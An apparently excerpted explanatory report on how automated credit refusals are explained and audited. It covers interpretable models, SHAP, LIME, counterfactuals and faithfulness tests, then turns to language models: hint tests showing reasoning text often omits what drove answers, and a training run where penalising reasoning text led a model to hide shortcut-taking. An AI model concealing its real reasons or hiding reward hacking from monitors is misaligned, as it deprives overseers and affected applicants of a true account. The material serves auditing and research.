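| All applicants | 28 (18 short) | 42 (22 short) | Debts |

Both methods are allowed, but they put different reasons first. To check the notice, an examiner would need her points, the averages at the time and the method the lender used. Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. That is more information about a single refusal than Article 12 guarantees. The regulation doesn't expressly mention the averages or the model version. Without them, an examiner could confirm that the lender gave reasons, but might not be able to confirm that they were the right ones.

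## Methods of explaining a decision and tests of whether the explanation is true

To check whether a refusal notice gives the right reasons, an examiner has to find out how the lender chose them. Lenders can use a model simple enough to read, divide the score among the inputs, work out what change would have reversed the decision, or pick from a list of standard reasons.

A hypothetical loan application shows how these methods differ. The lender scores applicants and approves anyone with at least 520 points. A low income alone lowers the score by 40 points and a missed payment alone lowers it by 60, but the two together lower it by 140 because the model deducts an extra 40 for the combination. The applicant has both, which lowers her score from 600 to 460, so the lender refuses her.

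| Income | Payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None missed | 600 | Loan |
| Low | None missed | 560 | Loan |
| Normal | One missed | 540 | Loan |
| Low | One missed | 460 | Refusal |

### Models simple enough to read

Credit scoring traditionally uses scorecards, which give points for each characteristic and add them up. Developers sort each characteristic into categories and calculate a "weight of evidence" for each category, as Sudjianto and Burakov explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). The weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the category's share among people who defaulted and its share among people who didn't. If 20 percent of defaulters and 10 percent of the others had missed a payment, the weight is ln(2), or about 0.69. The developers then multiply each weight by a coefficient that takes the other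 characteristics into account.

A plain scorecard can't reproduce the score in the invented loan example, because it deducts the same points for a missed payment whatever the applicant's income. It would deduct 100 points for both problems, not 140. An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input, so the deduction for income can change smoothly as income rises, but it has the same limit because it still scores each input separately and adds the results. Some additive models also include a surface for certain pairs of inputs, which scores the two together and could supply the missing 40 points.

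A rule list is a series of if-then statements that software checks in order. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example with three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest.

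The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS rules out most of them mathematically and found this one in under a minute.

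With any of these models, the calculation can serve as the explanation, so no approximation is necessary. However, the calculation still doesn't justify the threshold.

### Feature attribution

Many models, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees, are too complicated to read. For these, lenders can use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the output.

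LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates a complicated model near one case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the person's record.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

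LIME's explanation depends on how quickly the weight falls as the copies become less similar to the applicant's file. If LIME gives the four rows of the table above equal weight, its fitted model deducts 60 points for low income and 80 for the missed payment. If it ignores the clean file, which differs from the applicant's in both respects, the deductions become 80 and 100, even though the lender's model is the same.

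SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, the method from game theory that can also divide responsibility among an agent's steps. For input *j*, the value is

φ(*j*) = sum over all sets S without *j* of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *j*) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have reference values. The bracket with the factorials is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *j*. The formula therefore gives the average effect of changing input *j* from its reference value to the applicant's value, taken over every order in which the inputs can be changed one at a time.

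The invented loan has two inputs, so there are only two orders:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 600 to 560: −40 | 560 to 460: −100 |
| Missed payment first | 540 to 460: −80 | 600 to 540: −60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −60 | −80 |

The values add up to −140, the full difference between the applicant's score and the score for a clean file. The extra 40 points for the combination are split equally between the two inputs.

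With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually samples them or exploits the structure of the model. Someone also has to choose the reference values, which can come from one fixed profile, from other people in general, or from people who share the inputs in S. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that these choices answer different questions, so a lender that reports a SHAP value should also report the reference.

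### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed computing counterfactual explanations by searching for the most similar record that gets the desired result. For an applicant with record x, software looks for a record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model's output for the new record is f(x′), and the desired output is y′. The software increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies so that euros and months become comparable. Measuring distance this way tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

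The refused applicant has two short counterfactuals. She would have scored 540 with a normal income, or 560 without the missed payment, and either change alone would have got her the loan.

Attribution and counterfactuals therefore give different information. The Shapley values divide the 140-point difference between the applicant and a clean file into contributions from each factor, and the missed payment accounts for more of it. The counterfactuals show which changes would have taken her past 520.

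The applicant could be misled if she used the Shapley values to predict the effect of a change. Adding back the 60 points for income gives 520, but with a normal income she would score 540. If the threshold were 530, she would wrongly conclude that correcting her income couldn't get her the loan, and she might not complain about a misread bank statement.

Counterfactuals also have limits. Neither of the two above reveals that the lender penalises the combination. Rudin also objects that applicants need to know which change is easiest for them, and the lender usually doesn't know that. One person may find it easier to pay off debt, and another to get a better-paid job. The applicant can have a misread income corrected, but she can't undo a payment she really missed.

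### Standard reason codes

A reason code links a factor in a credit decision to a standard phrase, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender still needs a method for choosing which factors to report.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a method that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later tried to patent. The method groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, calculates each factor's Shapley value against the profile of an approved applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values.

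If the lender in the invented loan example used this method and reported only one reason, that reason would be the missed payment. The applicant wouldn't learn that the lender had her income wrong, even though correcting that error alone would have got her the loan.

A notice that lists several reasons can also omit the factors whose correction would reduce the risk most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method divides the 4 units equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would reduce the risk by 4 units, more than correcting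 either of the listed reasons.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but bring back the one that the court in Bayreuth guarded against. If two faults were each enough for the full penalty, correcting either one alone would change nothing, so both would seem harmless. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend no replacement rule and ask lenders to justify their ranking by the purpose of the notice.

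The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal, as it can with the points in Regulation B's commentary. Sudjianto and Burakov tested how often this happens in five simulated populations of borrowers. They had written the formula for default themselves, so they could compare the trained model with the true formula. They took 400 refused applicants from each population and compared each one with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these groups gave 32 percent of applicants a different main reason. Switching from the trained model to the true formula did so for only about 7 percent.

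In the most extreme case, an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. Compared with the random group, her late payment was by far the largest factor, and her credit use counted slightly in her favour. The similar group had all paid late too but used only 27 percent of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason when she was compared with them. Both explanations are correct, each for its own comparison group.

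### Deleting what the explanation lists

The most common test of whether an explanation is faithful to what the system did is to alter the inputs the explanation lists as important and see whether the output changes. Researchers call the result comprehensiveness. Another test, sufficiency, keeps only the listed inputs and checks whether the output stays the same.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of the missed payment. If an auditor removes the missed payment from her record, her score rises from 460 to 560 and she gets the loan. The explanation passes the deletion test because the missed payment was necessary for the refusal. If the auditor instead keeps the missed payment and gives her a normal income, her score is 540 and she still gets the loan. The explanation therefore fails the sufficiency test, since the missed payment wasn't enough by itself to cause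 the refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight published tests in a common mathematical form. For three of the tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they proved that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that researchers mostly agree on what faithfulness means, but that explanations often leave unclear what is being claimed about the model. A lender can resolve this by making the claim more precise. It would then use a deletion test to check "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" and a sufficiency test to check "a missed payment alone leads to refusal".

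Deleting an input can also create a record that no real person could have. For example, credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so a tester who changes only one of the three figures makes the record inconsistent. The model's output for such a record is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effect of changing the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training data.

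### Randomising the model and planting the truth

Another check is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced what image-recognition networks had learned with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the saliency maps before and after. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. Some kinds of map hardly changed, so they can't have reflected what the networks had learned. This check can expose a useless method, but passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

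Researchers can also test an explanation on an artificial case in which they know the right answer, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with simulated borrowers. This gives the clearest result of any test, but the result applies only to models and data like the artificial ones.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, combined planted answers with a test on real data. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turned each explanation into a set of curves, one per input, and predicted new cases by adding up the values read from the curves. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested partial dependence and accumulated local effects, which draw an average curve for each input.

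The scores below are averages over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | Intact explanation | Same explanation with its values shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

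LIME's low score is partly due to its default settings, which shrink the effects. When Selbæk and Hammer stretched each curve to fit, LIME's score rose to 0.76 and SHAP's to 0.82. SHAP's lead also depends on the data. It did very slightly worse than partial dependence on each of five artificial datasets with unrelated inputs. The inputs in real data are usually related, as income and debts are.

This test evaluates the general pattern of a method's explanations. It can't establish whether the explanation for one applicant is true, and it doesn't account for combinations of inputs, such as the one that lowered the applicant's score by an extra 40 points.

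Selbæk and Hammer then tested the measures of explanation quality. They damaged explanations by known amounts and checked how often each measure gave the intact version a better score. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Measure | Preferred the intact explanation (average) | Preferred it to a shuffled one |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98 percent | 100 percent |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 97 percent | 100 percent |
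| Max-sensitivity | 96 percent | 96 percent |
| Infidelity | 74 percent | 35 percent |
| Sparseness | 35 percent | 29 percent |
| Complexity | 32 percent | 28 percent |

Faithfulness correlation compares the attributions with how the model's output changes when groups of inputs are replaced. Infidelity is a similar test that uses small random changes, but it usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score, probably because shuffling does not change the size of the effects. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. They scored the damaged version as better about two times in three, so a lender that used these measures to choose its explanations would tend to choose false ones.

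Some checks are uninformative because a false explanation can easily pass them. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, but so would the values in an invented explanation that attributed all 140 points to income and none to the missed payment.

### Agreement between methods

Selbæk and Hammer, citing work by Krishna and colleagues, note that explanation methods regularly attribute the same prediction to different inputs. This limits how often agreement between methods can support an explanation when the truth is unknown.

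Some of this disagreement is noise. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so it can give the same applicant different explanations on different runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. But two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things, as with LIME's deductions of 80 and 100 points and SHAP's of 60 and 80.

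Agreement between two explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is true, because the methods may share a fault. For example, if both run the model on records that could not occur in reality, both may mislead in the same way.

Explanations that are good on average can still be worse for some groups of people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six attribution methods on many combinations of models, datasets and quality measures. For every method, the quality of explanations differed significantly by gender in at least about half of the combinations, including 59 percent for SHAP and 57 percent for LIME. A lender should therefore test its explanations separately for men and women.

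### Explanations that hide the real reason

These tests mostly assume that nobody is trying to cheat. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how an organisation could hide discrimination from LIME and common versions of SHAP. Both query a model with altered records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or gender on real records but used a harmless input on records that looked altered. The explanations then often listed the harmless input as the most important. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

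An auditor can avoid this trap by testing the model on realistic records, for instance by changing only the applicant's gender and rerunning the decision. This test depends on traceability, because the auditor needs evidence that the lender uses the model it handed over.

A lender can mislead people without changing the model. If a different comparison group gives a third of applicants a different main reason, a lender could pick the group that makes an embarrassing factor less prominent, and its notices would still be correct. Shanklin and colleagues cite research warning that providers may choose explanations that are hard to contest. This would be harder if the lender had to commit to a method in advance and save the method and comparison group with each decision.

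### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that organisations should stop explaining complicated models in high-stakes settings and use readable ones instead. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Wrong decisions about matters such as bail, parole and medical treatment can do people serious harm.
2. An explanation of a black box is a separate, simpler model of it. If the two matched perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the black box.
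3. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the people who rely on it can't tell which.
4. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.
5. Where the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and age, there is usually a readable model that is about as accurate.
6. Organisations should therefore use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

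To support the third premise, Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. An explanation that always agrees with the model may still rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica modelled the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use only inputs correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

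The second premise is true of an explanation of the whole model, but less so of an explanation of one decision. The statement "With a normal income you would have got the loan" is completely true of the refused applicant, and anyone with the model can confirm it, but that doesn't mean it could replace the model.

Rudin also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on explanations. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake (about 73 percent if the errors are independent). This is a good reason to prefer models with few inputs, and readable models often need only a few.

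Critics most often attack the fifth premise. In its favour, Rudin reports that the three-rule list predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Readable models were just as accurate, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin suggests a general reason, which is that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that such a model exists for every problem.

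Selbæk and Hammer reach the opposite conclusion, that an accurate black box with explanations does well, though they accept that their results don't settle questions such as whether people can contest a decision. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. The black boxes scored 0.917 on average and an additive model 0.900, while predictions rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895. None of the eight datasets concerned lending, and the researchers had excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values. The additive model also lacked terms for pairs of inputs, which might have closed some of its gap with the black boxes.

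Other comparisons also found small differences or none. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 tasks in drug research, in which black boxes were only slightly more accurate than readable models. The same review reports that Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off in public policy problems. They also found that readable models weren't inherently easier to explain, which counts against the fourth premise.

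Rudin makes two proposals for regulators. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses if an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. The milder proposal is hard to object to, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models varies and a lender can measure it on its own data.

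### Readable models that are too large to follow

A model can belong to a readable type and still be too complicated to follow, like the list of 400 rules that the lender might adopt. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, raises this problem with additive models that include surfaces for pairs of inputs. People can plot each surface, but the plots are often so irregular that an expert can't interpret them or compare them with existing knowledge of the subject. Koike restricts every surface to a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

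Rudin answers that a large model's decisions can still be explained briefly to each person. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent late payment and a high share of late payments overall. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one, because it is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file. This explains the refusal to the applicant, but it does not solve the other difficulties of the 400-rule list.

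Researchers often measure readability by size, such as the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs with a non-zero weight. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used such measures as stand-ins for readability when comparing 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. But ten rules and ten curves aren't equally easy to read, and they warn that there is no consistent way to compare readability across different types of model.

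Each measure also captures only part of the work of reading a model. The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of questions any applicant faces. Explaining one refusal from a tree of depth 10 takes at most ten questions, but the tree can have 1,024 different endings, and an auditor may have to check them all. The number of rules in a list leaves out how many conditions each rule contains. It also leaves out the effect of order, since an applicant who falls under the tenth rule must have failed to match the first nine. The number of curves in an additive model does not measure how irregular they are.

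Rudin supports the preference for small models with the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The finding is a good reason to expect people to struggle with 400 rules. But it concerns how much people can keep in mind, so it can't show that they understand five rules, which may use terms they have never heard. A short model can also be inaccurate or unfair. A lender can rule out models that are too large for anyone to follow, but only tests with applicants, employees and auditors can show whether they understand the rest.

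## Tracing a decision inside a language model

A language model is far larger than even a list of 400 rules. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, as having 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to calculate its output. If the lender lets its AI agent recommend refusals, an investigator can replay a run to find the step that led to the refusal, but that step may be a calculation that nobody can understand.

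The investigator can look for evidence about this calculation in the model's reasoning text, internal activity and training data. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate steps the model writes before its answer. Internal activity is the numbers the model computes as it produces the reasoning text and the answer.

Suppose the agent's reasoning text reads, "Her income is 1,400 euros, so she can't afford the repayments. Recommend refusal." The lender will probably want to file this as the reason for the refusal, but it first needs to know whether the text is faithful to what the model did.

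### Testing reasoning text with a hint

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for faithful reasoning text:

- Each step must matter, so that changing the income in the text would change the recommendation.
- The answer must depend on the written steps and not on something else, such as a manager's note in the file.
- The text must include every important cause, though not every calculation.
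- The reasoning must be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

The soundness condition fits badly with the others because a model can reason wrongly, and a faithful account of wrong reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues partly concede this when they write that soundness isn't a strict requirement.

Reasoning text can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. In one example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the longest side as 16 cm, then uses the correct length of 13 cm without mentioning the change and arrives at 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm.

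Researchers don't know all the causes of a model's answer, so they add one themselves. The usual test has four steps:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning text credits the hint.

The score is

cases in which the text credits the hint ÷ cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer

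Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard collections, one on many academic subjects and one on graduate-level science, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The reasoning text mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail don't indicate that a text is complete.

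Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and the text credited the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged by model from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

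DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in this test, almost twice its earlier result. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that reasoning text has become more faithful. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the supplier may have updated the model, and that the new test used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Text credited the hint |
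|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 percent |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9 percent |
| The question's data tags contained this answer | 69.9 percent |
| An automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7 percent |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 percent |

The two kinds of hint with the lowest rates most resemble what a lender's agent would find in a file. The file may contain a manager's note that the applicant seems risky, or last year's refusal. If either influences the agent, its reasoning text may well cite only the applicant's income.

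### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a text credits a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A search for key phrases classified 74.4 percent as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining texts raised this to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, classified 69.7 percent as faithful.

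The gap was widest for the professor's opinion. The phrase search with the panel counted 97.3 percent of these texts as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9 percent. A text can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent work. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, moving Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh. No human labelled the texts, so we don't know which score is closest to the truth.

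The stricter standard is more useful for a loan refusal. The reasoning text might mention the manager's note but attribute the refusal entirely to income. A phrase search would pass this text, but the applicant would get the wrong reason if the note had decided the case.

The test can also select the wrong cases. Language models may give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, so a few of the switches to the hinted answer may have been chance. In those cases, the text should not credit the hint. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider even a modest amount dangerous.

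The final answer contains less information than the reasoning text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer fell into four groups:

| Reasoning text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4 percent |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 55.4 percent |
| Omits the hint | Mentions it | 0.5 percent |
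| Omits the hint | Omits it | 11.8 percent |

This count used keywords, so it covers only mentions of the hint. Still, a lender that saved only the agent's final answer would have lost the mention in more than half of these cases. It should save the reasoning text too, even if applicants never see it.

If the explanation doesn't credit the manager's note, the lender can also remove the note and ask the model again. The new recommendation can't depend on the note, so leaving it out of the explanation is now correct. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its removal method gets a perfect score on the hint test. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and that a second model correctly identifies whether the explanation credits the hint. A perfect score would still cover only the planted hint, and the recommendation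 could depend on something else in the file that nobody thought to test.

Many researchers rely on reasoning text without such tests. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used reasoning text. About 22 percent, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the computation of the model that wrote it.

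### A penalty that made the text less complete

Developers often train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's reasoning text. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

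*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from the model's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent during training, while terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the text. The penalty therefore reduced discussion of shortcuts without stopping the shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the text, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The percentages come from a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

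A lender could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it trains its agent on past cases and penalises any reasoning text that mentions an applicant's nationality. The agent might stop mentioning nationality but still use it, and an auditor who read the texts would find nothing wrong. To detect this, the auditor would have to change the nationality in the file and rerun the decision.

Reasoning text can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Chen and colleagues, as cited by Young, found that when training increased a model's use of hints, its reasoning text mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

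### Legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret the model's internal computation. So they propose measuring the text's legibility, which is whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer.

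A language model scores each property from 0 to 4. It scores from the point of view of the user who set the task, so reasoning in a different language from the question gets 0 for legibility. The examples below are answers to an English question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

| Reasoning text | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem and all the arithmetic, in English | 4 | 4 |
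| The same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, without the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

Emmons and colleagues checked the scoring by damaging good texts. Garbling the words lowered the legibility score, and deleting important steps lowered coverage. They then scored five models on difficult science questions, mathematics questions and visual puzzles. Average legibility was between 97 and 100 percent of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95 and 99 percent.

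These results are consistent with the much lower scores in the hint tests. Suppose the manager's note caused the refusal but the text mentions only a low income and high repayments. If those facts are enough to justify a refusal, the text has full coverage even though it omits the real cause. Emmons and colleagues state that their measures are distinct from faithfulness.

They also scored only correct answers to hard questions. A model may need to write out its steps to get a hard question right, but it can reach the answer to an easy one first and add the steps afterwards. They excluded wrong answers because models tend to write unclear text when they are confused.

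Both restrictions make the results harder to apply to lending. Checking whether 1,400 euros covers rent and a repayment takes only a simple sum, which the model may not need to write out, and a refusal has no answer key. The lender could still use the two scores to notice that a new version of its agent writes less clearly than the old one, but near-perfect scores on mathematics and science problems are weak evidence about the agent's refusals.

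Coverage could also fall if models write down less of their reasoning, a change Emmons and colleagues warn about. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) carried a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking typical of reasoning models. A lender that relies on reasoning text should therefore repeat its checks whenever it changes models.

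### Attribution graphs

An investigator with access to a model's internal activity doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this activity with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how parts of a model contribute to one particular answer. Researchers build a graph in five steps:

1. They train a set of simpler components, called features, to imitate part of the model. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6.
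2. They run a prompt and note which features are active. They add a correction for anything the features fail to reproduce, so that the imitation gives the same output as the model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
4. They remove features that contribute little and group similar ones by hand.
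5. They suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Changing the original model is an important check on the graph, because the graph comes from an imitation of that model. A feature may be important in the imitation but have little effect in the original.

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimated the sum at roughly 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other found the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, much as a person recalls an entry in a multiplication table. Combining the two results gave 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

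When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The description is clear and would give the right answer, but it doesn't match the computation in the graph. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, and separately learned to calculate them.

Barez and colleagues cite this as a case of unfaithful reasoning text. But the model gave its description afterwards, so the example is better evidence against asking a model to explain a finished decision. If the lender asked its agent in March why it had recommended a refusal in January, the agent could give an equally plausible account of a method it never used.

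The difference between the two methods matters when a developer has to find the cause of a wrong answer. Suppose the model had answered 85. A developer who believed the model used the school method would look for a failure to carry the 1, but according to the graph, the fault would be a low estimate of the answer's size.

Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which a graph showed that the text a model wrote before its answer was unfaithful. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The text appeared to calculate an intermediate value of 0.8 and then multiply it by 5 to get 4, but the graph indicated that the model had started from the hinted 4 and worked backwards to 0.8.

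Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so they could easily give too favourable an impression of the method. The researchers needed hours to interpret a graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file may have many pages. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point, so a graph may show that the income figure contributed to a refusal without explaining why the model drew on that figure and ignored another.

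A lender that rents its model usually can't build such a graph, because it has no access to the parameters, so it would have to ask the supplier.

Using a model's internal activity takes less work with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise one thing from this activity, such as whether the model will follow a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports on work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, whose probes predicted, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a language model that read the entire reasoning text. Probes applied after the model had written the text did better than that language model.

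A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect, and its prediction doesn't explain how the hint affected the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to give more detail. It translates the activity in successive layers of the model into words, then uses a classifier trained on the results to find where the reasoning text becomes unfaithful.

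### Different analysts, different circuits

An explanation based on internal activity is more useful as evidence if a second analyst would reach the same one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this for circuit discovery, a related method that looks for the small set of connections responsible for a behaviour. The test used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 32,491 connections under the definition used. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

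Analysts who search for a circuit have to decide how to switch off a connection, how to measure whether the model still does the task, and how many connections to keep. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations. In 7,561 of them, the software found a circuit that met the required standard.

Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the model that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit involved few or many components. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time.

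The two most common statements contradicted each other. In 41.1 percent of the results, the behaviour was attributed to many components, mainly in the early layers, and in 28.5 percent it was attributed to a few components, mainly in the late layers. Statements can also differ without being opposites, for example when they give the same layers but a different number of components.

Mahale also measured how much of the disagreement remained under stricter conditions:

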